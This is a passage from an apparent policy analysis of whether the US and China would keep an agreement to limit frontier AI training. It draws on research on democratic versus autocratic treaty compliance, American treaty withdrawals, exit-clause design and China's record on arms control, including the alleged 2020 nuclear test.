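Secrecy helped the violators for a time. Allied inspectors could not find hard evidence of the German work in the Soviet Union, and the United States missed the preparations for the 1961 tests, the first years of work on the radar and the early development of the 9M729. But in each case outsiders learned the main facts before the cheating produced a decisive advantage. The gravest losses followed open rearmament by Germany after 1933 and Japan after 1934.

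Governments that knew of a violation often had other priorities. France wanted to punish Germany by occupying territory, while Britain preferred diplomacy and suspected French motives. The U.S. Congress wanted to save money on ships. During the INF dispute, a witness at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2017) advised that any response should keep the allies united as well as deny Russia a military advantage. Webster concludes in *From Versailles to Geneva* that the success of interwar disarmament always depended on the great powers' political will and self-interest.

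Slow responses matter more for AI because the time to respond could be short. Of these cases, only the American response to the Soviet tests came within 12 months, the window in Gan's main example. Governments might act faster if they believed a few months' lead in AI would be decisive. Washington could negotiate over the radar for six years because the radar posed little threat. But in the 1930s, Britain and the United States were also slow to respond to dangers that proved enormous.

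## Whether democracies keep treaties better than autocracies

Germany was a democracy when its army began to rearm in secret, and the CIA kept a stock of germ weapons against a president's orders. Such cases show that democracies sometimes cheat, but they don't show whether democracies cheat less often than autocracies. Political scientists have compared the records of many countries, but they have mostly studied currency rules, military alliances and trade, not arms control, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

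### How courts and elections could affect compliance

In a democracy, people outside the government can make cheating riskier for it. An independent court can rule against a government that breaks a treaty, at least where the treaty is part of domestic law. Opposition politicians and journalists can gain from exposing a violation. Companies and campaign groups that benefit from an agreement may lobby or sue to protect it. An AI agreement might get less of this support, because the companies with the most money at stake would be the developers it restrained.

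Voters can punish cheating too. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models this with a prisoners' dilemma in which foreign governments that catch a leader cheating refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by replacing the leader. This threat gives democratic leaders more reason to comply than autocrats who are hard to remove, but only if other governments can detect violations.

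Elections can also make a country less dependable. A new majority may dislike an agreement its predecessor made, and a leader who expects to leave office in a few years may care little about benefits that take decades to arrive. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, add that most citizens find it burdensome to take part in policymaking, which gives organized interest groups an advantage. When a new government takes office, the groups that gain influence may want to drop earlier promises.

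### Currency rules and the rule of law

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether regime type was linked to compliance with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise to let people exchange currency to pay for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions but rarely punishes violators, so a government short of foreign currency may be tempted to break the rule.

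Simmons analyzed up to 691 observations from 1982 to 1995, each covering one year in a country that had accepted the rule. The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a violation while the other factors stay the same. Democracy made no detectable difference, but the rule of law made a large one. Simmons measured the rule of law with a political risk firm's six-point scale, which scored how far citizens relied on courts and other established institutions to settle disputes. With all other factors at average levels, a country scoring 5.7 was 45 percentage points less likely to violate the rule than a country scoring 2.3.

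The premise that courts make democracies comply conflates democracy with the rule of law, but the two were only weakly related in these data, with a correlation of about 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. An elected government may have weak courts, and some autocracies keep their commercial promises. Saudi Arabia and Qatar had perfect records under Article VIII through 1997, as did the United States and Canada, whereas Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971 and Italy from 1975 to 1982. Democracy may still matter more than the regression suggests, because comparing countries with equally strong courts hides any effect that elections have by helping to keep courts independent.

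Simmons attributes the result to investors' reactions. A government known for stable law at home would alarm investors by breaking an international rule, while a government that often ignores property rights has little reputation to lose. Investors would be less useful for enforcing an AI agreement, because they could not react to a secret project and some would profit from a more capable model.

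The strongest predictor of violations in the study was how common they were among other countries in the region. A country was 62 points more likely to break the rule where violations were common than where they were rare. Countries with capable civil services also broke the rule more often, by 38 points over a similar range, probably because controlling currency takes skilled officials. The United States and China both have the skills to run a secret AI project. If the regional result applies to them, each would also be more likely to cheat when it believed the other was cheating, as Gan's model predicts.

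### Whether treaties change behavior

Countries tend to join treaties they expect to keep. Between 1967 and 1997, countries bound by Article VIII of the IMF agreement restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for other IMF members. After adjusting for economic conditions and recent policy, Simmons still found that accepting the rule lowered the probability of restrictions from 87 to 69 percent.

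Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data and compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, so that the two groups would differ in health for reasons unrelated to the drug. About four years before they accepted the IMF rule, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. From then on, they behaved much like countries that had already accepted it. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting the rule.

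Von Stein's statistical model also allowed for motives that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's belief in open markets. In this model, the legal commitment made a country 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that standard methods attribute to the treaty.

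Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that intend to comply and keep them compliant when circumstances change. They also noted that the new analysis had changed several things at once. When they changed only the treatment of selection, the estimated effect for countries that had recently lifted restrictions fell from 13.7 points to 9.8. Most of the gap between the two studies came from how each handled the passage of time. They also argued that the new method would give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. When they instead compared signatories with similar nonsignatories, their results were close to the original ones.

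These criticisms make the highest estimates of selection doubtful. But both sides agree that governments mostly sign treaties they expect to keep, which can create a misleading difference in compliance between democracies and autocracies.

Suppose that 60 of 100 democracies and 60 of 100 autocracies would keep a treaty, and the rest would break it. All the autocracies sign. The democracies are more cautious because their courts and voters would punish a violation, so the 60 that would comply sign, but only 5 of the other 40 do. Among the signatories, 60 of 65 democracies (92 percent) comply, compared with 60 percent of autocracies, even though the two groups were equally willing to keep the treaty.

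Democracies generally join more environmental agreements than other states do. But in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) argue that democratic leaders may avoid the more legally binding ones because they expect to be punished at home for any violation.

In the example, a democracy's signature is still useful information, because the democracies that sign are usually ones that will comply. But a government might join an AI pause because it sees no advantage in racing, then change its mind when a breakthrough occurs after signing. Its original good intentions would no longer help, so the agreement would have to constrain it.

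Screening can still keep some likely violators out. Von Stein suggests that Article VIII did this, because becoming a signatory took effort that governments with no intention of complying would not make. An AI agreement could similarly require both countries to declare their data centers and admit inspectors before any cap took effect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention without having to do anything comparable.

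### Treaties that ask for little

Compliance may also be high because many treaties are easy to keep. In a 1996 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states usually keep their agreements, but argued that this was often because the agreements required little more than the states would have done anyway. A country that plans to build 50 missiles can easily keep to a limit of 60, but that doesn't show whether it would keep to a limit of 20. Agreements that demand larger changes give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

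The same caution applies to the existing understandings between Washington and Beijing on AI. Both governments may keep humans involved in major military decisions simply because their generals prefer it. Their compliance would then be weak evidence of whether they would comply with a cap on training, which would require them to give up much more.

### Alliances in war

Alliances are a harder test, because keeping the promise can mean going to war. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states honored alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. Most research has concluded that democracies are less likely to violate alliances, and that alliances between democracies last longer.

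Gartzke and Gleditsch objected that the length of an alliance is a poor measure of the allies' reliability, because it also reflects how much each country wanted a formal alliance. If a democracy's informal promises are hard to believe, it gains more than other states from putting them in writing. Its alliances might then last longer even if it were no more dependable in a war. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore looked at whether allies intervened, and found that democracies were less reliable than other states.

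A third answer is that regime type makes no difference. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to the strategic situation and to how many opportunities a state has to break its word. In Gibler and Nieman's *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, democracies are no more reliable than other states once the statistical model accounts for how states develop. Its split-population model allows for cases in which a violation was never a realistic possibility. If democracies tend to be secure and their allies seldom call on them in difficult circumstances, an ordinary comparison could attribute to their institutions a record that is due more to their surroundings. The same paper finds that alliances formed during conflicts are especially unreliable, which is a reason to negotiate an AI agreement before a crisis.

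These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. None of their measures is close to compliance with an AI limit, which requires a government to refrain from doing something. An ally, by contrast, has to send soldiers to a war that its voters may oppose. A democracy that is slow to fight for others could still comply well with a limit, so the evidence that democracies are poor allies does little to answer the objection from asymmetric compliance.

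### New leaders and old promises

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that democracies were less likely than autocracies to end an alliance after a new leader came to power with different domestic supporters from their predecessor. This is evidence against the worry that changing majorities make democracies unreliable. The study focused on these shifts in support because a new leader with the same supporters has less reason to change course, so counting every change of leader would understate the danger.

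One explanation, from Leeds and Mattes's *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), is that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less incentive and less opportunity to change foreign policy. For example, a candidate may need support from beyond one narrow group to win, and then the legislature's consent to act.

Trade disputes follow a similar pattern. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) studied complaints at the World Trade Organization, where governments can accuse one another of breaking trade rules. A change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may even have reduced the risk. Disputes are an imperfect measure of cheating, though, because complaints may be unfounded and democracies are more likely to file them.

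On average, then, elections disturb international commitments less than one might expect. Some new leaders still overturn their predecessors' agreements, as when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Leadership changes are more disruptive in autocracies, but they happen less often. A 36-month pause, as in Gan's example, would always include an American congressional election but could easily fall within one Chinese leader's rule.

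### Violations that nobody sees

Compliance statistics, like the count of known nuclear cheats, include only detected violations, and closed societies may hide more than open ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 democracies and 30 of 100 autocracies secretly break a treaty. If outsiders detect 90% of the violations in democracies but only 30% in autocracies, they will know of nine violators in each group. A researcher would conclude that regime type makes no difference, although the autocracies cheated three times as often.

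A record built from Western accusations could also be biased in the opposite direction, exaggerating the difference between autocracies and democracies. Intelligence agencies search hardest where they expect to find cheating, and governments may prefer not to accuse their friends in public.

The research on currency rules and alliances largely avoids both problems, because the violations are hard to hide. Importers notice when they can't buy foreign currency, and anyone can see whether an ally has joined a war. This makes the statistics more trustworthy but less relevant to covert violation, which is what critics of an AI agreement fear. A government that cheats in secret hopes to avoid the damage to its reputation that a government openly restricting payments has accepted.

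Democracies and autocracies could therefore differ more in secret cheating than in open violations, because a free press and an opposition that can investigate the government should matter most when a violation is hidden. Democracies could still be less likely to hide a large AI project, even though democracy was found to have no effect on compliance with currency rules.

### Differences among autocracies

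Autocracies vary in how accountable their leaders are. In 2012, the political scientist Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether one person dominates the government and whether civilians or soldiers rule, according to the textbook chapter *Checks and Balances*.

| | Civilian rule | Military rule |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant leader | Boss | Strongman |
| Shared power | Machine | Junta |

Weeks predicted that machines would be the most peaceful of the four regime types. China would count as a machine under a collective party leadership and as a boss regime under one dominant leader. The prediction is about war, and applying it to treaties requires a further assumption. Senior officials who can keep a leader from starting a war might also prevent a risky treaty violation, but they might equally approve one. For example, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party, a collective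 body, authorized the expansion of the germ weapons program.

### What predicts compliance

The rule of law predicts compliance better than democracy does, although the evidence comes from a single currency rule that markets help to enforce. A change in the interests behind a leader also appears to matter more than a change of leader alone, and to matter most in autocracies. The type of autocracy may also matter, but the argument for this rests on reasoning about war. Democracy alone is a weak predictor of whether a government will openly break a promise, and studies of alliances disagree about whether it makes this more or less likely.

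Democracies may still be less willing than their rivals to cheat in secret, because courts, journalists and opposition parties make secrets harder to keep. Statistics on open violations cannot confirm this. Even a well-established average would be a poor guide to how two countries as unusual as the United States and China would behave. Their own records, and how easily each could hide a violation, are better evidence.

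## How democracies withdraw from agreements or fail to ratify them

The United States has openly left many agreements and failed to ratify others, but it is not known to have secretly broken an arms treaty on anything like the scale of the Soviet germ weapons program. A Chinese government considering an agreement to limit AI would therefore have more reason to fear that the Senate would reject it, or that the next president would leave it, than that the United States would cheat.

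### How the United States enters and leaves commitments

An American president can commit the country in four main ways.

| Form | Who must approve it | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Notice under the treaty's terms |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | Notice, though related laws stay until Congress repeals them |
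| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Notice |
| Political pledge | The president | Ceasing to observe it |

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end treaties, and presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, while a president can withdraw by sending an official letter. Rejoining may require another two-thirds vote.

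Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the government to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, but the first Trump administration gave notice without waiting. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI agreement in the same way, though a court might again decline to settle a dispute over withdrawal.

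### Agreements Washington rejected or left

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996. On October 13, 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against it, leaving it 19 votes short of approval. Opponents doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without tests and that monitors could detect small secret explosions by other countries. The treaty cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it, and VOA's *Fact, Fiction in China's Critique of U.S. Arms Control* listed the United States and China among eight that still had not done so in 2020. The United States had not tested since 1992, so it was observing the ban without having ratified the treaty.

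The ABM Treaty on missile defenses had the Senate's consent and lasted thirty years. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of exit clauses, recounts that Bush said the treaty hindered defenses against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. Moscow had removed the illegal Krasnoyarsk radar years earlier, but it still lost the treaty because of threats from other countries.

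The Iran nuclear deal was a political pledge, and Donald Trump abandoned it in May 2018 after calling it "horrible" and "one-sided". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo justified the exit by pointing to Iran's ballistic missiles, terrorism and conduct in the Middle East, according to VOA. The deal did little to limit any of these. Iran lost the benefits it had been promised even though international inspectors were still reporting that it was keeping to its nuclear limits.

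The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly aircraft with sensors over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had refused flights over two Russian-occupied regions of Georgia. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the country could not remain in arms agreements that the other side violated. A year earlier, Trump had withdrawn the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Senate had never approved. The White House said that treaty would "only constrain responsible countries". In both cases, the government justified withdrawing by arguing that the treaty would restrain the United States but not less scrupulous countries. This weakens the claim that a democracy would keep restraining itself while a rival cheated, at least when it knows about the cheating.

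Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 by executive agreement. Donald Trump announced a withdrawal the following year, citing economic pressure and disadvantages for American industry, according to IPS's *America's Climate Carousel* (2024). The agreement allowed no exits in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. Finke notes that no other party has left.

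In January 2026, Trump also ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations and agreements, according to *Global Multilateral Cooperation Stays Strong Despite U.S. Exits* (Liang and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The list included the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

Senate approval may still make an agreement last longer. The ABM Treaty survived five changes of president, while the Iran deal and American membership in Paris ended under Obama's immediate successor. These are only three cases, and the United States eventually left all three agreements. But if approval does help, a president who could not find 67 votes for an AI agreement would have to use one of the weaker forms.

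### What followed New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either side withdrawing. Its ten-year term could be extended once, by up to five years, and the two governments did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American noncompliance, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months ended, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's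 spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

The tone improved in November, when the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Days later, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a Russian state media report. Neither statement limits any weapon. The old limits lapsed because the treaty allowed no further extension and nobody had negotiated a replacement. An AI agreement with a fixed term could lapse in the same way.

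### Exits by other democracies

Canada avoided formally violating the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, by withdrawing in December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period covered by its emissions target. Its emissions were far above the target, and its environment minister had estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The other members had not cheated, but the five countries cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. An AI agreement between the United States and China could come under similar pressure if a third country began to catch up.

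### Why a partner may fear a lawful exit

International law treats withdrawal and violation differently. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also cite a serious breach by the other side or, under narrow conditions, a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw as grounds for leaving. Finke suggests that such a change might include a country outside an AI agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, though it accepts much of the text as customary law.

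A state that leaves lawfully gives warning, so its partner can prepare to stop complying too. But the partner may have made concessions it cannot take back. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before the United States left the nuclear deal. Under an AI agreement, China might show foreign inspectors its data centers, destroy chips, or give up years in which its companies could have caught up. If a new American president then withdrew, the United States would keep what the inspectors had learned and resume AI development with a lead.

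A formal notice period may also give less warning than it seems to, because a government can prepare its exit for years, while still complying, before it gives notice. Carnegie Endowment (2018) described a view often heard in Beijing that both Russia and the United States had long been secretly preparing to leave the INF Treaty.

Staying ready to resume work in case a rival cheats can make the rival suspicious. If American companies could restart training within a month, Chinese officials could reasonably think the United States was preparing to leave the agreement. The two governments could reduce this suspicion by agreeing on how much capacity each may keep in reserve and letting inspectors check it.

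### What rivals conclude from American exits

Russia has followed several American exits and refusals with its own. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It left Open Skies about a year after the United States did. In 2023, it revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban, saying it was matching the American position. Russia gave up little with some of these steps, since neither START II nor the test ban had entered into force, and it may have welcomed the excuse.

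Russian officials also say that American promises are unreliable. The Libertarian Institute's *Sergei Lavrov is Right* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov accusing Washington in February 2026 of "not being ready to fulfill agreements" that Trump and Putin had supposedly reached in Alaska. Lavrov's government had broken the INF Treaty, so his accusation is weak evidence about the United States, but it shows how easily a rival can use the American record to excuse its own conduct.

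Chinese officials have made similar complaints for years. In 2020, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, listed American withdrawals from the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies. VOA called the list misleading because it left out Washington's reasons, such as Russian violations, though all four withdrawals had taken place or been announced. A white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), accuses "this certain country" of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements. Wang (2026), in *中方严斥美国炮制“弹道导弹发射通报”涉华共同发言*, reports that China's disarmament ambassador accused the United States in August 2026 of tearing up agreements and quitting international groups. The ambassador was responding to American criticism of a Chinese missile test, so he had good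 reason to change the subject.

Chinese AI specialists worry more that American talk of safety hides an effort to hold China back. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese state media dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a global slowdown as a ploy to delay China's development. The executive had advocated tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any cooperation to be reciprocal and says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

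The American record may matter more in China because officials there view trust differently. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) explains that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often regard trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If so, good inspections might not reassure Beijing about a partner it expected to leave. Yet Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, favors limited technical cooperation, and China agreed to AI talks in 2026 with the president who had withdrawn the United States from the Iran deal, Open Skies and the Paris Agreement. In October, China's embassy in Washington said that arms control talks were also possible if the United States respected Beijing's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). The exits have damaged America's reputation without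 making China unwilling to negotiate. It is harder to tell whether they would stop China from accepting a burdensome limit, because Washington has not offered one.

### Reversals in American AI policy

American AI policy has changed direction several times since 2023. *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (Lu and Cai, 2025) describes how Biden's executive order of October 2023 became the basis for a system of federal safety standards. Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025. The next month, the United States refused to sign the final declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Worldcrunch noted that Britain also refused. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) counts these among the signs that Washington and Beijing now treat AI safety as a strategic issue.

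Rules on chip sales to China have changed even faster. In April 2025, the United States all but banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. In July, it allowed them again with conditions, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In May 2026, the Commerce Department approved purchases of the more powerful H200 by about ten Chinese companies, according to Fudan University, which cited Reuters. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. By November, the department was tightening access again.

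These reversals broke no international agreement, because none covered the policies concerned. But they show how quickly a president can undo a policy that rests on executive authority. An AI agreement made without congressional approval would rest on the same authority. Lu and Cai point out, however, that the second Trump administration kept some requirements for federal agencies to manage AI risks. Trump's understanding with Xi on military AI also resembles Biden's understanding with him on nuclear weapons, though neither requires much.

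Chip controls could cause a dispute even if Washington stayed in an agreement. China Daily (2025) complained that Biden's last chip restrictions would push AI in the opposite direction from the one the two countries had agreed on in Geneva, although those talks produced no published agreement on chips. A future agreement would need to specify whether export controls could continue, or Beijing might treat each new restriction as a breach.

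### How to design an exit clause

Finke examined the exit terms of eight agreements or groups of agreements on arms and the environment. None specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Most dealt only with a member that wanted to leave early, and their terms varied widely.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |
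| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 5 years, plus an optional 2 | 4 months |

The proposed agreement would limit the compute used in training and include China and the NATO countries. A new organization would spend five years working out what evidence of safety should allow the limit to rise. If the members could not agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke prefers this to a limit that simply expires on a set date, because developers who expected it to expire could spend the last years preparing to race.

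Members could withdraw earlier only because of "extraordinary events", a phrase borrowed from arms treaties. The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to resume work by the time the outsider was ready to start training.

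A notice period set that way protects members against an outsider, but it does less for a follower whose partner is the leader. Four months' notice would be useful to the United States if China left, since Gan gives a halted leader about twelve months before the follower overtakes it. If the United States left, China would start from behind however long the notice was. A longer period would give China more time to prepare but would also hold the United States back longer if a third country were catching up. The agreement could instead delay concessions that are hard to reverse, such as destroying chips, until both countries had complied for some time.

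A clause that allows withdrawal only after "extraordinary events" would not restrain a determined president, because each state decides for itself whether such events have occurred. The ABM Treaty had the same wording, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Any five-year agreement would also span at least one American presidential election. Beijing would get more assurance from approval by Congress than from stricter wording, if Congress also barred the president from withdrawing without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, as it has done for NATO.

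Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because Japan ended the treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed. Finke acknowledges that removing the right also carries a risk, because a government with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. An exit clause that makes it easier for the United States to withdraw could therefore also make China less likely to cheat, because a dissatisfied Chinese government could leave openly.

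## China's record on arms control, trade and technology agreements

China has not withdrawn from any major arms control treaty, but critics accuse it of joining agreements and then ignoring them, the behavior that the asymmetric compliance objection predicts. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy toward China under President Biden, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. He names no specific breach there, so China's record has to be judged from its individual commitments, which differ in legal force.

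| Commitment | Legal form | What China promised |
|---|---|---|
| Missile exports (1992, 1994, 2000) | Political pledges | Not to spread missiles able to carry nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Treaty signed but not ratified, plus a voluntary moratorium | No nuclear explosions |
| World Trade Organization (2001) | Binding treaty | Lower trade barriers and respect for rulings |
| Montreal Protocol (2010 deadline) | Binding treaty | No more production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer |
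| Commercial hacking (2015) | Political pledge | No theft of trade secrets to help companies |
| Phase One trade deal (2020) | Binding agreement with the United States | $200 billion in extra purchases over two years |

Some of the conduct that critics cite breaks none of these commitments. McGuire points to the smuggling of American chips and the distillation of American models. Smuggling breaks American law, and distillation breaks the developers' terms of use, but China never promised Washington to prevent either. Both show how badly China wants the technology, which is evidence of its motive to cheat more than of its record of keeping promises.

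### Missile exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier countries, applies its strictest rules to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. China isn't a member, but in early 1992 it promised Washington in writing to follow the guidelines. American intelligence agencies later concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with complete M-11 missiles in the early 1990s. Beijing maintained that the M-11 fell short of the range limit, which was true with a full payload but not with a lighter one. Washington imposed sanctions in 1993 and lifted them after China agreed, in October 1994, to treat any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limit as covered by the guidelines.

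In November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and two years later it published export controls. Most accusations since then have concerned parts and materials sold by Chinese companies. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods useful for such missiles. There are also signs of state involvement. CNN reported in 2021 that American intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia was building ballistic missiles with Chinese help. China's foreign ministry replied that the cooperation broke no international law, but it could still have broken the 2000 pledge.

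In a 2025 white paper carried by China Daily, China describes a coordinated system of export enforcement, with expert support teams and compliance training for companies. The system exists, but the repeated sanctions suggest that China applies it unevenly. China did better on nuclear exports. In 1997 it promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it dropped a plan to build a uranium conversion plant there, though Iran later built the plant itself.

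### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

China conducted 45 known nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Until a signatory ratifies a treaty or makes clear that it won't, international law requires it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. China and the other recognized nuclear powers have also promised to suspend testing.

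On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

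The public evidence is one small seismic signal. The CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the treaty, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. In a statement the same day, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. After the United States published the exact time, 9:18 GMT, the CTBTO added on February 17 that its sensors had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the organization could not determine the cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, but quoting only the first makes the American claim look weaker than it is.

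NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found the signal independently. The event's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is typical of explosions, but small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the test site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large and that a test could have taken place elsewhere or left no visible traces.

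The American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret. According to Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, it ruled out an earthquake and a mining blast, and estimated a yield equal to about five tons of conventional explosive. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, says that members of Congress with access to assessments from the Biden years have not disputed them, and takes this as a sign of solid intelligence. The paper also notes that the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997, and that a large conventional explosion, or a permitted experiment without a chain reaction, could have misled analysts here too.

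China calls the accusation groundless. Its disarmament envoy said the country had "always adhered" to the moratorium, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Chinese diplomats also say the United States is fabricating a pretext for its own tests, as JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records. The timing makes this claim somewhat more plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the accusation.

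China has made its denial harder to believe by withholding data. The treaty's monitoring network includes stations in China, and the State Department said in June 2020 that China frequently blocked their data, as quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) reports the same restrictions, along with an expansion of the test site between 2020 and 2024. China may be withholding data to protect information about its weapons even if its denial is true, but outsiders then can't confirm the denial.

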